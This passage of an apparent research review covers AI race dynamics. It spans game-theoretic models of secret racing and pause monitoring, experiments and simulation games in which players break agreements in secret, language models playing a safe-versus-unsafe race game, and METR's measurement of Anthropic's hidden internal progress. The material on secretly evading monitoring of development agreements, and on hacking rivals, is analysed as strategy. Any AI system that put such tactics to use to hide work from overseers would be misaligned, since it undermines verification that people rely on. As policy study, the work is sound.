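The model comes closest to pre-emptive loosening when the lag is longer than L\*. A firm then gives up restraint because it expects its rival to do the same, without having seen any sign of this. But the firm still expects to be level with its rival. A real developer that did not know whether it was ahead might have another reason to speed up, in which case the cutoffs in the table are too generous.

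The assumption that only deployed models are dangerous is more doubtful. While the firms pace, their deployed models are exactly at the safety threshold, but their unreleased models are already gL above it. The theoretical model treats this excess, about 0.13 at a lag of 0.27, as harmless. OpenAI had to pause staff access to an internal model because of behaviour that its tests had missed, so internal use clearly carries some risk. If hidden models could cause the disaster, firms would have to keep their internal models within the threshold and release models well below it. Secret racing would also become less attractive, because the danger would begin before the extra profits did.

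The firms also know the lag exactly, and neither can change it. Every AI model comes out after L units of time, so a firm always finds out if its rival has raced in secret. In reality, a developer could keep releasing models at the agreed pace while holding back its best ones for its own research, and its rival would see nothing wrong.

In the model, a firm that sees a rival's release knows exactly how fast the rival was working. A real firm might also make the opposite mistake, taking progress that came from extra computing power or a lucky idea as evidence of a broken promise. Under a grim trigger, one such mistake would start a permanent race.

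### When hidden models speed up research

The lag model also leaves out internal acceleration. A firm's top speed is always 1, however capable its hidden models are, so a secret racer gains ground at a steady rate. If its models instead doubled its speed smoothly over the lag, its average speed would be about 1.44. With g at 0.5, its lead when the rival noticed would be nearly twice as large. The lead would then keep growing, because the secret racer would still be faster than its rival.

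*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this feedback in a model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. AI capability in the model ranges from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the upper end as at the lower end. Each country can secretly resume work and pays for monitoring to catch the other doing so.

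The key quantity in this model is the response window, the time a country has to act on a secret advance before it is too late. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, even though they are not using it to build better models. In Gan's main example, the weaker country is six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stayed paused. Two years later, it would need 5.74 months.

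A shorter window requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, and several of the inputs come from a forecasting group's judgments. The direction of the effect is more useful than the dates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cutoff lag is constant because the firms' top speed is constant. If growing computing power keeps raising the speed at which a developer can advance in secret, a deployment lag that was acceptable when a pause began could later become too long, even if developers became no more secretive.

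The result is also worse for close competitors. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Leading AI companies in the same country may well be closer to this case than to Gan's main example.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

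*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (first version July 2026), studies delayed news that a rival has stopped, rather than sped up as in the models above. Two firms advance at the same speed until one or both stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Development creates a danger that lasts until both firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from its existing technology, but its profit shrinks while its rival continues to improve.

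When the danger is large compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh see the same attitude in remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

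If each firm could see immediately when the other had stopped, development would never go past a certain point in any equilibrium. At that point, further development would not be worth the risk even to a firm that assumed, too optimistically, that its rival would make no more progress. Neither firm would go further, because a firm that stopped there would know that its rival would see it and stop as well.

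Now suppose that one firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than continuing to race, so racing for ever becomes an equilibrium.

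A deployment lag would produce this kind of delay. A developer that stopped training today could keep releasing models it had already built, so for weeks or months it would still seem to its rivals to be making progress.

For a constant hazard λ that is greater than α, racing for ever is an equilibrium when ω is below

rα / (λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh use r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives a limit of 1/15. In this example, poor monitoring can keep a race going by itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. Monitoring that slow is extremely poor, because with a hazard of 1 a disaster would arrive after an average of one unit of racing. Even then, there are other equilibria in which the firms stop.

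In this example, every equilibrium above the limit ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would prefer that the other stop first, so both may continue for a while. But when detection is fast, the firm that stops last gains very little, and the expected overrun falls roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

The outcome changes when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh first called a firm's belief that its rival is willing to stop "trust", but the August version of their paper calls it "perceived rationality". A rival that never stops need not be irrational in the everyday sense, since a developer that thought the danger was exaggerated would also keep going.

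If two firms are willing to end the race, they can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out.

When firms agree to stop together, each is tempted to cheat by stopping only after it learns that its rival has stopped. Waiting protects a firm from being the only one to stop, but it prolongs the danger if the rival has kept its word. Faster detection shortens the wait and so makes cheating more attractive. For a firm that stops first, faster detection has only benefits, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

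The table shows both effects for the values above, when each firm believes there is about an 8.3% chance (odds of 0.09 to 1) that its rival is willing to stop. The entries are expected payoffs in units of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Stop together as agreed | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
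| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 4, each firm does better by keeping the agreement than by waiting for proof, so the firms can stop together. When the delay is 1.25, waiting for proof is better and the agreement fails. Since stopping first is still worse than racing, every equilibrium is then a race that ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about 0.56.

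For a given speed of detection, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, no willing firm ever stops. When trust is medium, stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When trust is high, a firm can gain by stopping first, so there is no equilibrium in which the firms are certain to race for ever. Faster detection widens the low and high zones until the medium zone disappears.

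Even in the high zone, two willing firms may still race forever. The paper's upper limit on the chance of this is about 90% in the bottom row of the table, and it would be about 30% even with instant detection. These figures are worst cases rather than predictions, but they suggest that monitoring is a poor substitute for trust.

With Fudenberg and Koh's values, faster detection first hurts and later helps only if each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Below that range, the firms race unless detection is very fast. Above it, faster detection doesn't remove the chance of stopping. The range depends on the size of the danger. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the same formulas give a range of 57% to 70%, which is a much more ordinary level of distrust.

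In the September paper, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. The firms in that model are already pacing, neither doubts that the other is willing to, and each is watching for evidence that the other has cheated. Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop gives a firm a reason to wait for proof. If AI developers doubt each other in this way, early, partial improvements in monitoring could help less than expected, and it would be risky to judge the value of transparency from them.

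The assumptions that stopping is permanent and that the danger disappears afterwards are both strong. A developer that pauses keeps most of its staff and chips. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support an early stop, but it might also keep a race going beyond the usual limit.

They also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped, as it would if existing AI models could still cause a disaster. Stopping then only keeps the danger from growing. A high but constant danger gives firms no reason to stop, because they face it whether or not they do. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of capability prolongs the race, since firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

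## Experiments and simulation games

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments show how people choose when they are less systematic. In the experiment most like an AI race, players could see everything about each other. The studies that hid rivals' progress used contests with no safety choice, so the available evidence doesn't directly show how hidden progress affects choices about safety.

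### A race with everything on view

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

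Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last one. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser kept its earnings no matter how many unsafe choices it had made. After each round, players saw both companies' choices, earnings, setback risk and progress.

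The two earnings columns in this table follow from the rules of the game and assume a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum setback risk | Average earnings if both always play safe | Average earnings if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
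| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

A player could do better still by being slightly less careful than the other. At the 90% level, a player who made one unsafe choice in nine rounds beat a rival who always played safe, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That player earned about 99 points on average, while the rival earned 8.6. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, falling slightly behind sharply reduces a player's payoff, which gives players a strong reason to worry about even a small gap.

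High risk restrained people much less than one would expect from the table. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered one comparison of risk levels, between 60% and 90%, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later. That group chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

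Players' general taste for risk didn't predict whether they chose unsafe development either. Players had shown this taste before the race by picking one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum.

### Provocation and falling behind

After the planned comparisons found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how choices depended on the state of the race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs, and the clearest pattern was retaliation. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%.

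This result is weaker under the preregistered statistical method, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. With that method, if a player who had just played safe had an even chance of playing unsafe next, an unsafe move by the rival would raise that chance to about 57%, compared with 65% in the main analysis. The effect also narrowly misses statistical significance. The pairing was random, so if the two players in a pair behaved alike, they probably influenced each other, but they may have done so over the whole race rather than from one round to the next.

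The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect is only just significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis controls for the player's first choice in the race. Players chose unsafe development 58% of the time, so fewer than half of the decisions can have followed a round in which both players were safe.

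In other situations, the estimates go in the opposite direction. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead were more likely to make another. In a simpler analysis that averages over all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the difference is not statistically significant. One likely reason for the association is that unsafe choices help players get ahead, so the leaders include many people who would have chosen unsafely anyway.

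A contestant's position in a race probably affects how much risk they take. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which contestants often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the prize. Their own data fit that pattern in one situation and are inconclusive in others.

### When players can only suspect that they are behind

Players in this experiment knew when they were half a step behind, so it doesn't show how people act when they have to guess, as AI developers usually do. People who have to guess could plausibly assume the worst and cut safety when knowing the true positions would have reassured them, or they could relax because they see no sign that they are losing.

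The same goes for retaliation, because players were responding to a choice they had seen. If they couldn't see each other's choices, an unsafe move wouldn't provoke retaliation, and caution might last longer. Or players might retaliate against unsafe moves they wrongly suspected the other side of making.

The first round is the closest the experiment comes to pre-emptive loosening, because players had no evidence about each other yet. Many people chose unsafe development immediately, and those who did were somewhat more likely to choose it later. They may have feared their rival, but unsafe development also had a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did, so even players without that fear had a reason to choose it. Players also knew that both companies started level, which AI developers can't assume.

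A direct test would need only a small change to the game. One group would see the rival's progress as before, a second would see it several rounds late, and a third would not see it at all. Before each choice, players would write down how far ahead or behind they thought they were. If hidden progress leads players to loosen safety pre-emptively, pairs who are level should make more unsafe choices when they can't see that they are. The setback would also have to hurt both players, as an AI disaster would, because in the original game a player who expected to lose had nothing to fear from being reckless.

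### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records per model with the records of 340 people from the original experiment. They also fitted a statistical classifier to each group's choices to see which of five facts about the race best predicted those choices: the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the gap in progress, the maximum risk or the round number.

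| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Opponent's last move |
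| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but it didn't choose in the same way as people. Several models were also far more rigid than people. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the 10% risk level and almost never at 90%. People showed all eleven of the common patterns identified in the opening rounds, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of just two. Comparing 340 people with 60 records may explain part of that difference, but not much of it, because the model's play was so uniform.

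The human row also needs some caution. The opponent's last move was the best of the five predictors, but all five together predicted people's choices with only 54% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Most of what influenced people's choices was not in the recorded state of the race.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five companies, using only the two OpenAI models and no people. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors.

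In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%), as would be expected if falling behind led it to take more risks. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders made unsafe choices more often (63%) than companies in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that those leaders were ahead because they had often played unsafely. The human data have the same problem, that unsafe play can affect a company's position, and only an experiment that assigns positions at random would remove it.

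Instructions greatly affected how the models played. In the five of seven models tested for this, replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. None of the seven took a separate test in which an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

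Using language models to try out a version of the game with hidden progress would be cheap, but the results would mostly reflect the wording of the prompt if a sentence about the executive's character can move them by half the scale or more.

### Contests that hide rivals' progress

Economists have studied hidden progress directly, in contests where people choose only how hard to work. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) used data from 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Prizes averaged about $30,000. Kaggle updates a public leaderboard with every submission, so each team can see how it compares with the others.

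All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not directly compare them with contests that lacked one. Instead, they built a model of how a team decides whether to make another submission or give up, and estimated teams' costs and abilities from the data. They then simulated the contests with teams seeing only their own scores. In the simulation, submissions fell by 21% on average, and the best score in a contest fell by 1.7%.

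The drop came mainly from the stronger teams. Without a leaderboard, a team stops when its own score seems good enough. A strong team may reach that point early and stop without knowing that another team is ahead. Weak teams, by contrast, keep going because they can't see that they have no chance of winning. In the model's results, weak teams submitted more when the leaderboard was hidden, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

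If AI developers behaved like Kaggle teams, hidden progress would make the strongest of them work less hard, contrary to what the hypothesis of pre-emptive loosening suggests. But the comparison is limited, because Lemus and Marshall measured submissions and scores in prediction contests, where teams have no safety precautions to drop. A Kaggle team can also decide that it has done enough and wait for the closing date, whereas the AI industry has no closing date and a developer that stopped improving its models would lose customers.

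The effect of showing the leaderboard also varied a lot between contests. In about a fifth of them, showing it lowered the best score. It encouraged more submissions where each one cost a lot relative to the prize, and where strong teams' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often and trailing teams had reason to think they could catch up. AI development is also expensive and its lead has changed hands, so visible progress might stimulate effort more there than in the average contest.

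Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised trial with 220 students in 44 contests. Each contest had five students, a ten-day limit and a $50 gift card for the winner. Half of the contests had a leaderboard, and those without one received roughly 8 submissions each, compared with 39. Their best scores were also lower, by 0.057 against an average of 0.192.

These very large effects overstate what hiding rivals' progress would do. The students without a leaderboard got no feedback, so they didn't know how accurate their own predictions were, whereas AI developers can always test their own models. The 21% estimate is therefore a better guide, although it depends on the assumptions of the model behind it.

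*Experimenting with contests for experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017), a laboratory study, found the opposite. It used innovation contests in which nobody knew in advance whether success was possible. In public contests, everyone saw all the contestants' past successes and failures, while in private contests they saw only their own. Private contests did better, whether the first to succeed took the whole prize or all who succeeded shared it.

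Uncertainty about whether success was possible probably explains the difference. When a rival fails in public, the others learn that the task may be hopeless and have a reason to stop trying. On Kaggle, everybody knows a better score is possible, and a rival's success shows how much more work it will take. AI research resembles both settings. A release shows competitors that a capability can be built and encourages them to build it. Failed training runs stay inside the company, so competitors may keep working on an idea that has already failed elsewhere.

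Disclosure can also be partial. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) shows mathematically that a contest designer who wants to maximize effort should withhold feedback at first and then announce each success immediately. Hiding a method is also different from hiding a score. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a two-week programming tournament in which Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani varied the rules on disclosure, which changed both the amount and the kind of innovation. A developer that keeps a model in-house hides both its score and its method, so neither type of study matches its situation exactly.

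Even a good public ranking leaves doubt about who is ahead. Kaggle calculates its public scores from one part of the test data and decides the winner on the rest. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, yet the team at the top of the final public leaderboard won in only 29 of the 57 contests. The best teams' scores are so close that a small error changes their order. Published test results for leading AI models could have the same weakness.

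### Simulation games with secret moves

Role-playing games come closer to the real situation, because players can make secret moves and lie about them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The sessions took place well before companies used AI for as much of their research as they do now.

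Four teams usually took part, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The aim was to develop an AI system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, which represented two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to use its research capacity. It could keep either choice secret. All teams committed to their choices before learning what the others had chosen. A facilitator then decided the results, sometimes with dice, and told each team privately how its secret moves had turned out.

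Teams relied heavily on secrecy, and in most games players secretly did things they publicly condemned. In one example from the paper, Microsoft signed a treaty to hold back research until safety work had caught up, then continued the research in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity said no.

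Research was also hard to keep secret. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised a team near the end of a game, when the team believed its lead was safe. For a team doing secret research, winning often depended on whether it could hack others or keep them out. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Both published research and secret research that the other side had discovered could provoke such an attack.

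In the games Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, when all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other as fast as they could. This is compatible with the view that hidden progress changes little. However, the paper doesn't report how often companies raced when research was secret, so the two conditions can't be compared.

Companies tended to neglect safety until the end, whether they pursued the final technology secretly or openly, even though they had spent much of the game telling governments how important it was. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its system the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. The result is more striking because many of these players knew a good deal about AI risk. However, the game was nearly over, and a team that waited would have given up its chance of winning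 to avoid a fictional disaster.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a build-up of military forces seemed less destabilising than a build-up of hacking capability. They suggest this could be because teams had to build up their forces in public but could often develop hacking capability in private. They also note that players seemed to regard a hack as a smaller breach of the rules than a military attack, which would explain the difference even if secrecy had no effect.

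The results of these games can't be used to estimate rates, such as the share of companies that would break an agreement. Facilitators decided the outcome of each action, and they differed in how they handled matters such as the safety of an advanced system. They also made agreements easier or harder to break depending on how much work the teams had put into verification. How often teams benefited from cheating therefore reflects the facilitators' views about verification as well as the players' choices.

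The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They made technology advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, and set up the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They had discussed the games with each other for years and relied largely on memory. Only 17 of the 43 games had written records, so nobody can check their claims that something happened in "most" games.

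The players were not typical decision-makers either. They were recruited mostly by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and only four of the sessions were for groups from AI companies. Secret moves were also allowed in every session, so the results can't be compared with games played without them. To test whether secrecy changes how teams play, researchers could run the same scenario many times, allowing secret moves in half of the sessions and replacing the facilitator's judgement with fixed rules. The results would still come from people playing for an afternoon with no real company at stake.

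## Measurements of the hidden gap and what outsiders can see

In 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, measure its hidden progress. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, studying whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change came from AI. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish, so a rival reading the report learned much less than METR did.

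### What METR could examine

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team did about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

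The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to try those models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it depended on scores that Anthropic had recorded. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. METR's access was therefore narrower than an embedded evaluator's would be, and it ended after eleven weeks.

### How much faster Anthropic was moving

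METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests into one score, so that a model from 2024 can be compared with one from 2026 even though the older tests have become too easy. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

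The interval understates the estimate's uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can grade. Some members disagreed, and METR said that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR based its judgement partly on evidence it couldn't publish, so readers can't reproduce that judgement from the index alone.

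The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, which is more a reason to distrust the comparisons between companies that a rival needs.

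With a three-month deployment lag, Anthropic is 4.2 months ahead of what outsiders can see on release day if progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, and 5.7 months ahead if it is 1.9 times as fast. These gaps are measured in months of progress at the old pace. Across METR's whole range of assumptions, the gap runs from 3.3 to 8.7 months. Even a team that spent eleven weeks inside the company could not narrow this part of the uncertainty much.

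### How much of the speed came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the reasons for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

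Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at less than half. His objection concerns the computing power used for experiments, which is separate from the computing power used to train the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them on, and some of the resulting progress comes from that purchase. He uses a formula from earlier work in which

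software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and computing power 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% would put AI's share at 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's answer.

For competition, it matters how much of the rise came from AI and how much from extra computing power, even if the company bought that power because AI had made it more useful. Any rich company can buy computing power, and large purchases are hard to hide. But only the company that has a hidden model can use it, and a better model may then speed up work on the next one. In a simple split of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 using METR's figure, and to less than 1.45 using Tadepalli's.

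### The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report

Three months before METR published its assessment, Anthropic described the pace of its research in a risk report. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI had made that research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR read both the public report and a private version.

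According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was slightly below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that the pace had risen 1.97-fold by one leading indicator. METR thought that telling readers the figure was about two would have been more informative than telling them it was below two.

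Nothing in the public sentence was false, but a rival could reasonably have read it as a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5. Chan and Huamani quote METR's overall verdict that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A rival that assumed a speedup of 1.3 and a three-month lag would have estimated the gap on release day at 3.9 months of progress at the old pace, whereas a speedup of 1.97 gives 5.9 months.

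METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July 15 models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the models had crossed it, although they had much the same data.

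Anthropic's reports have had other weaknesses that outside readers would struggle to find. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's case inadequate and agreed with its conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

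### The size of the gap

METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so its chart shows hidden and public models on the same timeline. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, LessWrong, November 2026) uses that chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model was ahead by about 5 AECI points on average. Other ways of counting gave between 4.5 and 5.4 points, and the highest figure accounts for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, one of its public models.

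A point on the index means little until it is converted into time. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year. The table uses this as the old pace and multiplies it by METR's figure of 1.9 to get the new pace. The result is approximate because Anthropic and METR fitted their trends to slightly different sets of models.

| Average gap in index points | Months of progress at the old pace | Months of progress at 1.9 times the old pace |
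|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 5.4 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

A rival moving as fast as Anthropic now does would need about ten weeks to cover the average gap. Some descriptions of life inside the companies suggest a much longer one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, writes that staff already work with models the rest of us may not see for a year or two.

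Parekh's larger point is that Anthropic can use its models on a much larger scale than its customers can. He describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model wrote 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer making full use of a $200-a-month subscription would get about 3 million in that time. Even if Anthropic released every model on the day it finished it, the gap would remain large for ordinary users, though not for a rival with its own data centres.

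Brinton's figure may be slightly too low, since a small group of staff can use a model before most employees do. It may also overstate what rivals don't know. It compares what employees could use with what the public could use, but a company can publish a model's results without selling access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. A rival can use the published scores to help judge its own position, even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

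### What public models show about pace

A rival that looked only at generally available models would have missed most of the change. Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, scored about one point above Anthropic's old trend line, well within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above it.

Mowshowitz (2026) says that even with Mythos Preview included, one could still argue from public models that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). He thinks the newer internal models rule this out, and they raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Brinsa, METR concluded more cautiously that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

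How a rival should respond depends on which reading is right. If Anthropic made a single jump, a rival is behind by a fixed amount and can catch up by moving slightly faster. If Anthropic's pace has permanently increased, a rival that keeps its old pace falls further behind every month.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outsider's analysis of the Mythos jump, shows how hard it was to choose between these explanations. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model. If so, the jump might have come from computing power and been temporary. The author could not find reliable estimates of the computing power behind recent models. METR, which had Anthropic's figures, could rule out training compute as the cause of the wider acceleration.

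*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is getting harder to measure how good even public models are at the skills that matter for AI research, so the public side of the comparison is becoming less certain too. Rivals can at least run their own tests on public models.

### Figures that companies publish about themselves

Developers publish a good deal about their own productivity, and several outsiders have tried to estimate from this how fast they are progressing. These are some of the figures that were publicly available during 2026.

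*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded from Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, assuming that a line of code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

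| Date in 2026 | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.6 times | Speed of research engineering, estimated from outside |
| June | 8 times | Code merged per engineer at Anthropic |
| July | More than 2 times | Output per Anthropic researcher, inferred by Kwa |
| August | Less than 2 times | Anthropic's research speed compared with having no AI help |
| September | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up given in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by Mowshowitz |
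| November | About 2 times | Anthropic's rate of improvement compared with its earlier rate, estimated by METR |

The figures are consistent because each measures something different. But a rival that mistook the eightfold rise in code for an eightfold rise in progress would overestimate progress by a factor of about four and believe itself much further behind than it was.

The hardest step is converting a gain in labour into a gain in overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must improve more than twice as fast. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three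 times as fast.

Better methods in turn require both researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the speed of improvement grows with the square root of labour. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

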